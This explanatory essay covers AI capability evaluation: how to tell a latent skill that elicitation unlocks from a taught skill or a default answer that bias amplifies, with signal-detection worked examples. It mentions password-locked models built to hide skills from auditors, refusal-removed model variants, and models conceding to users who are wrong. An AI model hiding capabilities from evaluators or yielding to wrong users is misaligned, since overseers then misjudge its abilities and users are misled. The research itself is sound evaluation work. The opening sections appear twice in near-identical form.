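# Telling an unlocked capability from an amplified default answer in AI evaluation

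## What does it mean to elicit a capability, and what else can raise a score?

In AI testing, elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, through prompting, steering, tools or light training. Companies and governments that test large language models (the systems behind chatbots) need it because a model's answer to a plain question is often a poor guide to what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to split a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several attempts, and "scaffolds", which are programs that run the model repeatedly and guide it as it refines its work. According to the institute, these techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used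 for training.

A higher score after an attempt to elicit a capability sometimes reflects a skill the model already had but wasn't showing. But a change that only makes the model answer "yes" more often will also raise its score on any test where most of the right answers are "yes".

Most research on this problem uses prompting, activation steering or fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, for example by adding instructions, worked examples or a request to reason before answering. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Researchers often make the vector by averaging the activations that accompany a task or behaviour (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*). Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen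 examples, which changes its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. In the experiments of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found no rigorous definition of having a capability, so they offer an informal one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask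 the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French-English dictionary, because a model that knows no French could then look the words up.

A latent capability is a skill that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues call such a skill "hidden" from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt brings it out, and they built models with deliberately hidden skills to test elicitation methods. Under their definition, it is much easier to prove that a model has a skill than that it lacks one, because a single successful prompt is enough to prove the skill is there, but a better prompt may still exist however many have failed.

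The definition covers only prompts, so it leaves out skills that fine-tuning could easily bring out, even though anyone with a copy of the model's parameters could exploit those too. But once elicitation includes light training, as it usually does in work on dangerous capabilities, the dictionary problem returns, because enough training can teach a model French it didn't know. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this capability creation. They distinguish it from elicitation using "accessible support", which is the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They need the word "practically" because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in the strict sense it could already produce almost anything. If a correct solution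 turns up once in fifty attempts and training makes it turn up every time, the training has elicited it, whereas a solution that no realistic number of attempts would have produced has been created. Li and Liu stress that a gain after training does not by itself show which of the two happened.

This scheme has a gap. A model that answers "no" to most questions can also produce the word "yes", so training it to answer "yes" to everything makes an already accessible behaviour more likely. The test of accessible support alone would count this as elicitation, although no skill is involved.

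### Three explanations of a higher score

A gain can therefore come from a latent capability the intervention unlocked, a skill it taught, or a default answer it amplified. A response bias is a tendency to favour some answer regardless of the input. The default prior is the distribution of answers a model gives when the task input is missing or uninformative. One could estimate it by sending a model the prompt "Answer yes or no" many times with no question attached and counting each answer.

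Models do have such biases, and they can differ from human ones. People tend to agree with survey statements. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts. In English, rewording a neutral choice between two options as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This seems to be a bias towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreeing, because four of the five models still leaned towards "no" when Braun asked whether they *disagreed* with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement. He found no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

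The three explanations predict different results when an evaluator changes the test. "Reversed key" below means asking the opposite of each question, for instance "Is this code safe?" instead of "Is this code vulnerable?", so that every correct "yes" becomes "no".

| Change to the test | Unlocked skill | Taught skill | Amplified default |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Gain holds | Gain holds if the training generalised, and vanishes if the model memorised answers | Gain holds while the mix of right answers stays the same |
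| Reversed key | Gain holds | Gain holds, unless the training tied it to particular answer words | Gain turns into a loss |
| Missing input | Gain vanishes | Gain vanishes | Gain remains |

New items are the usual safeguard against memorised answers, but they are nearly useless against bias. New questions from the same source will have roughly the same share of "yes" answers, so a model that favours "yes" will do as well as before. Reversing the answer key is a better test. When Shih and colleagues kept a task the same but remapped its output labels, the unsteered models followed the new labelling. The steering vector's effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label, so the vector was not contributing an abstract signal for "the correct answer".

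No row of the table distinguishes an unlocked skill from a well-taught one. The starting score doesn't either, because a model with a latent skill and a model without it can start with identical performance, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The amount of information that training has to supply should differ between the two models, but measuring it takes a different kind of experiment.

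### The model that always answers "yes"

Take a test of 100 yes/no questions on which "yes" is correct for 70. Suppose a model ignores the question and answers "yes" with probability *p*. It earns the 70 "yes" items at rate *p* and the 30 "no" items at rate 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*.

On a yes/no test where 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that answers "yes" half the time at random scores 50% on average. Steering it to always answer "yes" raises its score to 70%. It would still score 70% if the questions were deleted and only the instruction to answer remained, and it would score 30% if the answer key were reversed. A model that began by always answering "no" would gain forty points from the same steering, again without using the questions.

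Compare a model that does read the questions and is right on 70% of each kind. It gets 49 of the "yes" items and 21 of the "no" items, which also makes 70%. Without the questions it falls back to whatever its default earns, and with the key reversed it stays at 70%. Scoring the two kinds of item separately already exposes the difference: the always-yes model has 100% on one kind and 0% on the other, an average of 50%, exactly where it stood before the steering. (Signal detection theory makes the separation more general, with one measure for skill, d′, and another for bias, c.)

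Something similar happens in published benchmarks. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) studied tests in which a model judges whether a function in a program contains a security flaw. Many such tests report F1, which combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share of flawed functions it flags. On a set where half the functions are flawed, a rule that flags each function with fixed probability *p*, without reading it, has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*), so flagging every function gives 0.67.

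Cichoń and Dmitruk then used pairs, each made of a flawed function and its repaired version, and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the first and cleared the second. On 1,000 such pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of seven models, at 0.67, but it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and got 11% of pairs right. Grok 4.3 had almost the same F1 and got 25% right. GPT-5.2 had some ability to tell the functions apart, since it reversed only 2% of pairs by clearing the flawed function and flagging the repaired one, but its F1 score did not show how limited that ability was. For 37 of the 68 models in the study, the difference between the rates of correct and reversed pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a rule that ignores the code.

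Three kinds of behaviour are often called "guessing", and they produce different results on these tests. The simplest is a constant answer, such as "yes" every time. Another is a prior over answers, a spread of responses that does not depend on the question. On the test above, a model that answers "yes" to a random 70% of questions scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. It may seem more responsive to the questions than the always-yes model because its answers vary, but it scores below that model's 70%.

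A good guess from part of the input does depend on what the model reads. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of flawed and repaired functions, the repaired one was longer 87.5% of the time, since repairs usually add code. Always picking the shorter function as the flawed one would therefore be right that often, without any understanding of the code. Deleting the code makes this guess impossible, but scrambling it while keeping its length does not. So a score that collapses when all the input is removed may still have come from a shortcut.

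Steering can also amplify a preference that differs from question to question. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between a model's activations on correct and wrong answers, and added it to the small open model Gemma-3-4B on two benchmarks, one about social bias and one about safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had already given more probability, whether correct or wrong. Because this lean comes from the question, it is not strictly a default prior. Still, whether such a vector raises the score depends on how often the model already leaned towards the correct answer.

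### When a bias hides a skill

Bias can lower a score as easily as raise it. If a model could answer all 100 questions in the example but has a habit of replying "no", it scores 30%. If it refuses every question and the test counts refusals as errors, it scores zero. A prompt that removes either habit would reveal a skill, and the evaluator would be right to call the result elicitation, even though the prompt only shifted a bias. In Braun's data, one model made very few false "yes" errors on a set of contract clauses about competition (9 cases, or 2%), so wordings that pushed it towards "no" made it less accurate. Another model made false "yes" errors on 48% of a set about confidentiality, and pushing it towards "no" made it more accurate.

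Cichoń and Dmitruk also found signs of hidden skill in the code tests. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to pick the flawed function out of each pair. On pairs of nearly equal length, it succeeded between 72% and 83% of the time across 67 models. In the six models where they compared the methods directly, the models' own verdicts ranked the pairs correctly only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. I would not yet call this a latent capability, though.

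## What does it mean to elicit a capability, and what else can raise a score?

In AI testing, elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has, through prompting, steering, tools or light training. Companies and governments that test large language models (the systems behind chatbots) need it because a model's answer to a plain question often doesn't show what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to split a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several attempts, and "scaffolds", programs that run the model repeatedly and guide it as it refines its work. According to the institute, the gains can match those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

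A higher score after elicitation sometimes reveals a skill the model already had. But a change that only makes the model answer "yes" more often will also raise its score on any test where most of the right answers are "yes".

The interventions that matter most here are prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, such as instructions, worked examples or a request to reason before answering. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes a common way to make this vector, which is to average the activations that accompany a task or behaviour. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its parameters,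 the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. In the experiments of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) knew of no rigorous definition of a capability, so *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gives an informal one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself supply the skill, gets the model to exhibit it. In their example, translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator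 but could not contain a French-English dictionary, because a model that knows no French could then look the words up.

A latent capability is a skill that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues call such a skill "hidden" from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt brings it out, and they built models with deliberately hidden skills to test elicitation methods. Under their definition, it is much easier to prove that a model has a skill than that it lacks one, because a single successful prompt shows the skill is there, but a better prompt might exist no matter how many have failed.

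The definition covers only prompts, so it leaves out skills that light fine-tuning could bring out, even though anyone with a copy of the model's parameters could exploit those too. But including light training brings back the dictionary problem in another form, because enough training can teach a model any amount of French. Training that gives a model a skill it lacked is teaching, which Li and Liu (2026) call capability creation in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They separate it from elicitation using "accessible support", the behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They limit this to what is practical because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in the strict sense it could already produce anything. If a correct solution appears once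 in fifty attempts and training makes it appear every time, the training has elicited it, whereas training that yields a solution no realistic number of attempts would have produced has created a capability. Li and Liu stress that a gain after training does not by itself show which of the two happened.

However, the test of accessible support alone would count some training as elicitation even though the model has shown no skill. For example, a model that answers "no" to most questions can already produce the word "yes", so training it to answer "yes" to everything makes an available behaviour more likely and would pass the test.

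### Three explanations of a higher score

A gain can therefore come from a latent capability that the intervention unlocked, a skill that it taught, or a default answer that it amplified. A response bias is a tendency to favour some answer regardless of the input. The default prior is the distribution of answers a model gives when the task input is missing or uninformative. One could estimate it by prompting a model many times with "Answer yes or no" and no question, then counting each answer.

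Models do have such biases, though not always the same ones as people. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this tendency, using questions about legal texts. In English, rewording a neutral choice between two options as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. A further test suggests that most of the models favoured the answer "no" itself, rather than disagreement. When Braun asked whether the model *disagreed* with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still leaned towards "no". He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

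The three explanations predict different results when an evaluator changes the test. "Reversed key" below means that each question is reversed, for example from "Is this code vulnerable?" to "Is this code safe?", so that every correct "yes" becomes "no".

| Change to the test | Unlocked skill | Taught skill | Amplified default |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Gain holds | Gain holds if the training generalised, and vanishes if the model memorised answers | Gain holds while the mix of right answers stays the same |
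| Reversed key | Gain holds | Gain holds, unless the training tied it to particular answer words | Gain turns into a loss |
| Missing input | Gain vanishes | Gain vanishes | Gain remains |

New items are the usual safeguard against memorised answers, but they are nearly useless against bias. New questions from the same source will have roughly the same share of "yes" answers, so a model that favours "yes" will do as well on them as before. Reversing the answer key is a better test. When Shih and colleagues kept a task the same but remapped its output labels, the unsteered models followed the new labelling. The steering vector's effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label. This means the vector was not simply adding an abstract signal for "the correct answer".

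No row of the table separates an unlocked skill from a well-taught one. The starting score does not help either, because a model with a latent skill and a model with no skill can start with identical performance, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The two models should differ in how much information the training has to supply, but measuring that takes a different kind of experiment.

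### The model that always answers "yes"

Take a test of 100 yes/no questions on which "yes" is correct for 70. Suppose a model ignores the question and answers "yes" with probability *p*. It earns the 70 "yes" items at rate *p* and the 30 "no" items at rate 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*.

Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 70% of the questions on a yes/no test. A model that answers "yes" half the time at random scores 50% on average. If steering makes it always answer "yes", its score rises to 70%, and it would still score 70% if the questions were deleted and only the instruction to answer remained. If the answer key were reversed, it would score 30%. A model that always answered "no" before the same steering would gain forty points, also without using the questions.

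Compare a model that does read the questions and is right on 70% of each kind. It gets 49 of the "yes" items and 21 of the "no" items, which also makes 70%. Without the questions it falls back to whatever its default earns, and with the key reversed it stays at 70%. Scoring the two kinds of item separately already exposes the difference: the always-yes model has 100% on one kind and 0% on the other, an average of 50%, exactly where it stood before the steering. (Signal detection theory makes the separation more general, with one measure for skill, d′, and another for bias, c.)

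Something similar happens in published benchmarks. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) studies tests that ask a model whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. These tests are often scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's alarms that are correct with the share of flawed functions it catches. On a set where half the functions are flawed, a rule that flags each function with fixed probability *p*, without reading it, has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*), so flagging every function gives 0.67.

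Cichoń and Dmitruk then paired each flawed function with its repaired version and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the first and cleared the second. On 1,000 such pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of seven models, at 0.67, but it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% of pairs right. Grok 4.3 had almost the same F1 and got 25% right. GPT-5.2 had some ability to tell flawed code from repaired code, since it reversed the two in only 2% of pairs, but its F1 didn't show how limited that ability was. For 37 of the 68 models in the study, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a rule that ignores the code.

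### Constant answers, priors and partial guesses

"Guessing" covers several behaviours that respond differently to these tests. The simplest is a constant answer, such as "yes" every time. Another is a prior over answers, a spread of responses that does not depend on the question. On the test above, a model that answers "yes" to a random 70% of questions scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% on average. It looks more attentive than the always-yes model because its answers vary, but it scores below that model's 70%.

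A good guess from part of the input, by contrast, depends on what the model reads. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the repaired function was the longer one 87.5% of the time, since repairs usually add code. A rule that picks the shorter function as the flawed one would therefore be right about that often without analyzing the code. Deleting the code makes this guess impossible, but scrambling it while keeping its length does not. So the effect of removing input depends on which part is removed, and a score that collapses when all of it is removed may still have come from a shortcut.

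Steering can also amplify a preference that differs from question to question. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector from the difference between a model's activations on correct and wrong answers, and added it to the small open model Gemma-3-4B on a social-bias benchmark and a safety benchmark. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had already given more probability, whether correct or wrong. This preference comes from the question, so it is not strictly a default prior, but whether such a vector raises the score still depends on how often the model already preferred the correct answer.

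### When a bias hides a skill

Bias can lower a score as well as raise it. If a model could answer all 100 questions in the example but habitually replies "no", it scores 30%. If it refuses every question and the test counts refusals as errors, it scores zero. A prompt that removes either habit would reveal a skill, and the evaluator would be right to call the result elicitation, even though the prompt only shifted a bias. In Braun's data, pushing a model towards "no" lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. One model made very few false "yes" errors on a set of contract clauses about competition (9 cases, or 2%), so wordings that pushed it towards "no" made it less accurate. Another had a false "yes" rate of 48% on a set about confidentiality, and the same push made it more accurate.

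The code tests also contain a hint of hidden skill. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to pick the flawed function out of each pair. On pairs of nearly equal length, it succeeded 72% to 83% of the time across 67 models. They also scored six models' own verdicts over all pairs, and these ranked the two functions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. These results don't establish a latent capability, because the probe learned from labelled examples, mostly picked up code that repairs add, and fell to near chance where a repair had removed code. The study also didn't test whether the models can use the signal.

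Removing refusals is an obvious way to look for a skill behind a bias, but in the same study it mostly changed the default answer. The study included variants of eight models from which developers had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. Seven of the eight told flawed from repaired code about as well as before. One variant of Qwen3-4B cleared both functions in 74% of pairs, up from 47%. The variant of gpt-oss-20b instead flagged both functions in 99% of pairs and lost what ability it had to tell them apart.

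### Why the difference matters for judging danger

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways developers look for dangerous skills. They prompt a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, or they fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. Either method could change the model's default answers, its skill, or both, and an evaluator should interpret a gain differently depending on which changed.

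A latent skill is the most worrying case. Donoway and colleagues note that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out, whereas teaching a model a new skill presents a higher and more predictable barrier. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) observes that people have in many cases elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. By then, copies of an openly released model can't be recalled. An evaluator who dismisses a gain from a latent skill as bias will underestimate the model. The opposite mistake is to count an amplified default as a dangerous skill. A model that marks every function in a program as vulnerable doesn't help an attacker find a way in, even if its F1 score is high.

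## How can skill be separated from response bias in a score?

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to give one of the two answers. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts. One problem they studied closely resembles elicitation in AI evaluation. People under hypnosis sometimes recall more, but they also "recall" more things that never happened. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the number of correct memories cannot show whether hypnosis improves memory or only makes people report memories they are unsure of.

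### Hits, false alarms and a cut-off

In the earlier example of a model that judges whether functions contain security flaws, a "yes" to a flawed function is a hit, and a "yes" to a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed functions that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of sound functions that it flags.

The theory assumes that each function gives the model some amount of evidence for a flaw, expressed as a single number. Flawed functions give more evidence on average, but the amount varies within both groups, so plotting them gives two overlapping bell curves. The model answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. H is the share of the "flawed" curve above the criterion, and FA is the share of the "sound" curve above it. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. Hits can increase while false alarms decrease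 only if the curves overlap less.

Two formulas recover the position of the curves and the cut-off from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, below which a proportion p of the area lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and a value of 0 means that the answers don't distinguish the cases. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering "no", and a negative c means it is biased toward "yes".

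### A gain of 15 points with no added skill

Suppose the model flags 60% of flawed functions and 20% of sound ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, d′ is about 1.10 and c is about 0.29. With a new prompt, the rates rise to 86.3% and 50%. Since z(0.863) is 1.094 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is still about 1.1, but c has fallen to −0.55. The new prompt has lowered the model's cut-off for flagging a function without improving its ability to tell flawed functions from sound ones.

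On a test where 80% of the functions are flawed, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 64% with the old prompt and 0.8 × 0.863 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 79% with the new one. Despite this 15-point gain, the new score is still below the 80% that a program would get by printing "yes" every time. If the evaluator lowered the cut-off further, to the best point for this test, accuracy would reach about 82%. Any higher score would require a higher d′.

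| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 86.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.55 |
| Accuracy when "yes" is right for 80% of items | 64% | 79% |
| Accuracy when "yes" is right for 50% of items | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy when "yes" is right for 20% of items | 76% | 57% |

Real models come close to this pattern. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models concede when a user disputes what they said. When the user appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded 56% of the time when the user was right and 5% when the user was wrong. When the user simply persisted, the rates were 83% and 21%. Estimated d′ was 1.72 in both conditions, while c fell from 0.73 to −0.07.

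### Balanced items and reversed questions

With equal numbers of flawed and sound functions, the gain in the example disappears, and accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. An evaluator can get the same result from the original unbalanced test by calculating balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on flawed functions and its accuracy on sound ones.

Balanced accuracy still depends on the criterion. It is highest when the criterion lies midway between the peaks, so a prompt that moves a very reluctant model towards the middle will raise it even if d′ stays the same. It also doesn't show which answer a model favours. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether two small models could judge when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even where it should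 have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Another check is to reverse the question to "Is this function safe?", which makes "yes" correct for only 20% of the items. If the new prompt made the model favour the *word* "yes", with the same rates of correct and incorrect "yes" answers as on the original question, accuracy falls from 76% to 57%. If the prompt instead made the model quicker to suspect a flaw under either wording, the model will answer "no, not safe" more often, and accuracy will rise from 64% to 79%, just as it did on the original test. Reversing the question exposes a preference for an answer word but can miss a lower threshold for calling something a flaw, whereas balancing the items exposes both.

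### Whether a moved criterion counts as elicitation

One view is that a pure criterion shift elicits no capability. The model still ranks the functions by suspiciousness in the same order, and the prompt changes only how suspicious a function must be to get a "yes". This view is convincing in the worked example because the model's score already reflected its skill. With a d′ of 1.1, the best possible balanced accuracy is 71%, and the model had 70% before anyone changed the prompt.

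On the opposing view, a model with a latent capability already has the sensitivity, so eliciting the capability should not change the underlying d′. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a model that fits this description. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

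The model's probabilities were more informative than its answers. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES" and used the result to rank the conclusions. The ranking's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, was 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. The model scored "YES" above "NO" for every item, but usually by a wider margin when "YES" was right. The researchers then shifted the cut-off by a single number, fitted on logical structures other than those tested, which raised accuracy to 81%.

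Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 82% and the average preference moved from 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off to almost exactly on it, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy reached 90%. No cut-off on the original evidence could have reached that level, so the reasoning probably added some discrimination.

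The four examples count as elicitation because they removed a habit of answering "YES" that had hidden a skill. The same fix can't work when the model has no sensitivity to begin with. Villuri and colleagues also asked the model where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. It again answered "YES" to every proposed position, but the AUC was 0.54, so shifting the cut-off would hardly have helped. A criterion shift is therefore elicitation when the model could already rank the cases but its answers did not show it. The evidence for that ability has to come from the ranking, because a score can rise with or without it.

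How much a shift matters in practice also depends on how much work it takes to check the flagged functions. If 10 of 1,000 functions are flawed, the old prompt in the worked example would flag about 204 functions and catch 6 of the flaws, and the new one would flag about 504 and catch between 8 and 9. An attacker who can test each flagged function automatically would benefit from the new prompt, even though the model has no more skill than before. Someone who has to read them all by hand would probably prefer the old prompt.

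### Do sensitivity and criterion move separately in language models?

Everything above assumes that bias can change while sensitivity stays the same. Experimenters check this in people by changing something that should affect only bias, such as the reward for a hit. Three studies from 2026 tried comparable manipulations on language models, with mixed results.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and stated in the prompt what share of the texts came from an AI. The study used six open base models, which had only had their initial training on large amounts of text, and their post-trained versions, which developers had turned into assistants. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should make a model more likely to answer "AI" without helping it tell the texts apart.

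That is roughly what happened. Across 72 comparisons, covering both base and post-trained models, the criterion moved in 48, always towards "AI". In the other 24 it couldn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and in 28 comparisons the change was larger than sampling error would explain. Laubrock also looked separately at the 14 comparisons in which the model wasn't stuck on one answer in either condition. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while d′ did so in only three and changed by 0.10 on average. So a small rise in d′ after a change of prompt is weak evidence of skill, since a sentence about base rates can produce one too.

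Post-training changed how strongly that sentence affected the models. For an ideal observer, going from 20% to 80% shifts the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because post-training had made their log-odds more extreme in general. A hint in the prompt can therefore shift an assistant's bias much further than its base model's.

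Some of Laubrock's sensitivities were below zero. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, meaning it leaned more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI ones. Bias cannot explain this, because a bias shifts all texts in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. The model's answers tracked a real difference between the texts, but with the labels reversed.

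Dong and colleagues built a test on which the strength of the evidence is known in advance. Each question describes an object or place in some state, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A rule computes how much closer to normal the tool would bring things, on a scale from −3 to +3. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score:

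P(yes) = σ(*a*(score − τ))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope *a* corresponds to sensitivity, since a steep curve means the answers depend heavily on the evidence. The crossing point τ is the score at which the curve passes one half, and it corresponds to the criterion. A τ of 0 matches the rule, and a positive τ means the model answers "yes" less often than it should.

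The researchers fitted 44 open models. Within a family, the slope mostly rose with size, from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion one. The crossing point was much less predictable. Two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. With reasoning switched off, the researchers could estimate the crossing point well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act.

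To see how much of the reluctance came from a preference for the word "no", Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means act. A preference for "no" raises τ in the original wording and lowers it in the reversed one. Half the difference between the two values therefore estimates the word preference, and their average estimates the threshold on the evidence. A model with a τ of +4 on the original questions and −3 on the reversed ones would have a word preference of 3.5 and a threshold of only 0.5. Four models looked much like this, with a strong preference for "no" and a threshold near zero. The other twelve were still reluctant after the correction.

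The measure has some limitations. The "yes" rates jumped once, between −1 and 0, and were flat on either side, rather than climbing steadily with the evidence. In 9 of the 21 models they never reached one half, so τ for those models comes from extending the curve beyond the data. τ also closely follows c divided by d′, so better sensitivity moves it towards zero even if c stays the same. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank of τ.

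They also showed how moving each quantity affects a score. They steered Qwen3-8B towards "yes" and then trained an unsteered copy to imitate the steered one. On questions outside the training set, the criterion τ went from +2.33 to −2.11 and accuracy rose from 60% to 64%, while the slope went from 0.47 to 0.55, which was too small a change to distinguish from noise. Training the same model on correct answers instead raised the slope to 1.09 and accuracy to 78%. The gain from moving the criterion also depended on where a model started. On another test of tool use, a Mistral model already made nearly every call it should, and the same kind of shift lowered its score by about ten points.

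Temperature controls how much chance enters when a model picks each next word. It might seem to affect only response bias, because it leaves the model's parameters and underlying scores unchanged. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature moves only the criterion. Three models answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The "signal" cases were correct answers, and the evidence was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer.

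Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion steadily, as predicted, but it also raised the AUC by between 0.07 and 0.15. The AUC did not rise because the models got better at the questions. On one set of trivia questions, the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59% correct to 34% over the same range. A higher temperature spread out the log-probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate, and it also changed which answers the model gave. In a hearing test, the tone stays the same when the listener becomes more cautious, but here the answers being judged changed with the temperature. This result concerns confidence in free-text answers, so it doesn't show that temperature would change d′ on a yes/no test. It is still a good reason to hold temperature fixed when comparing two prompts.

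### Where the measures break down

If a model makes no false alarms, z(0) is minus infinity and d′ has no finite value. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the count of hits and to the count of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. The corrected d′ then depends on the size of the test. A model with a hit rate of 60% and no false alarms gets a d′ of about 2.2 if there were 20 sound functions, and about 3.1 if there were 200. In the simulations in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995), this correction always made d′ too low on average, while the main alternative could make it too high or too low.

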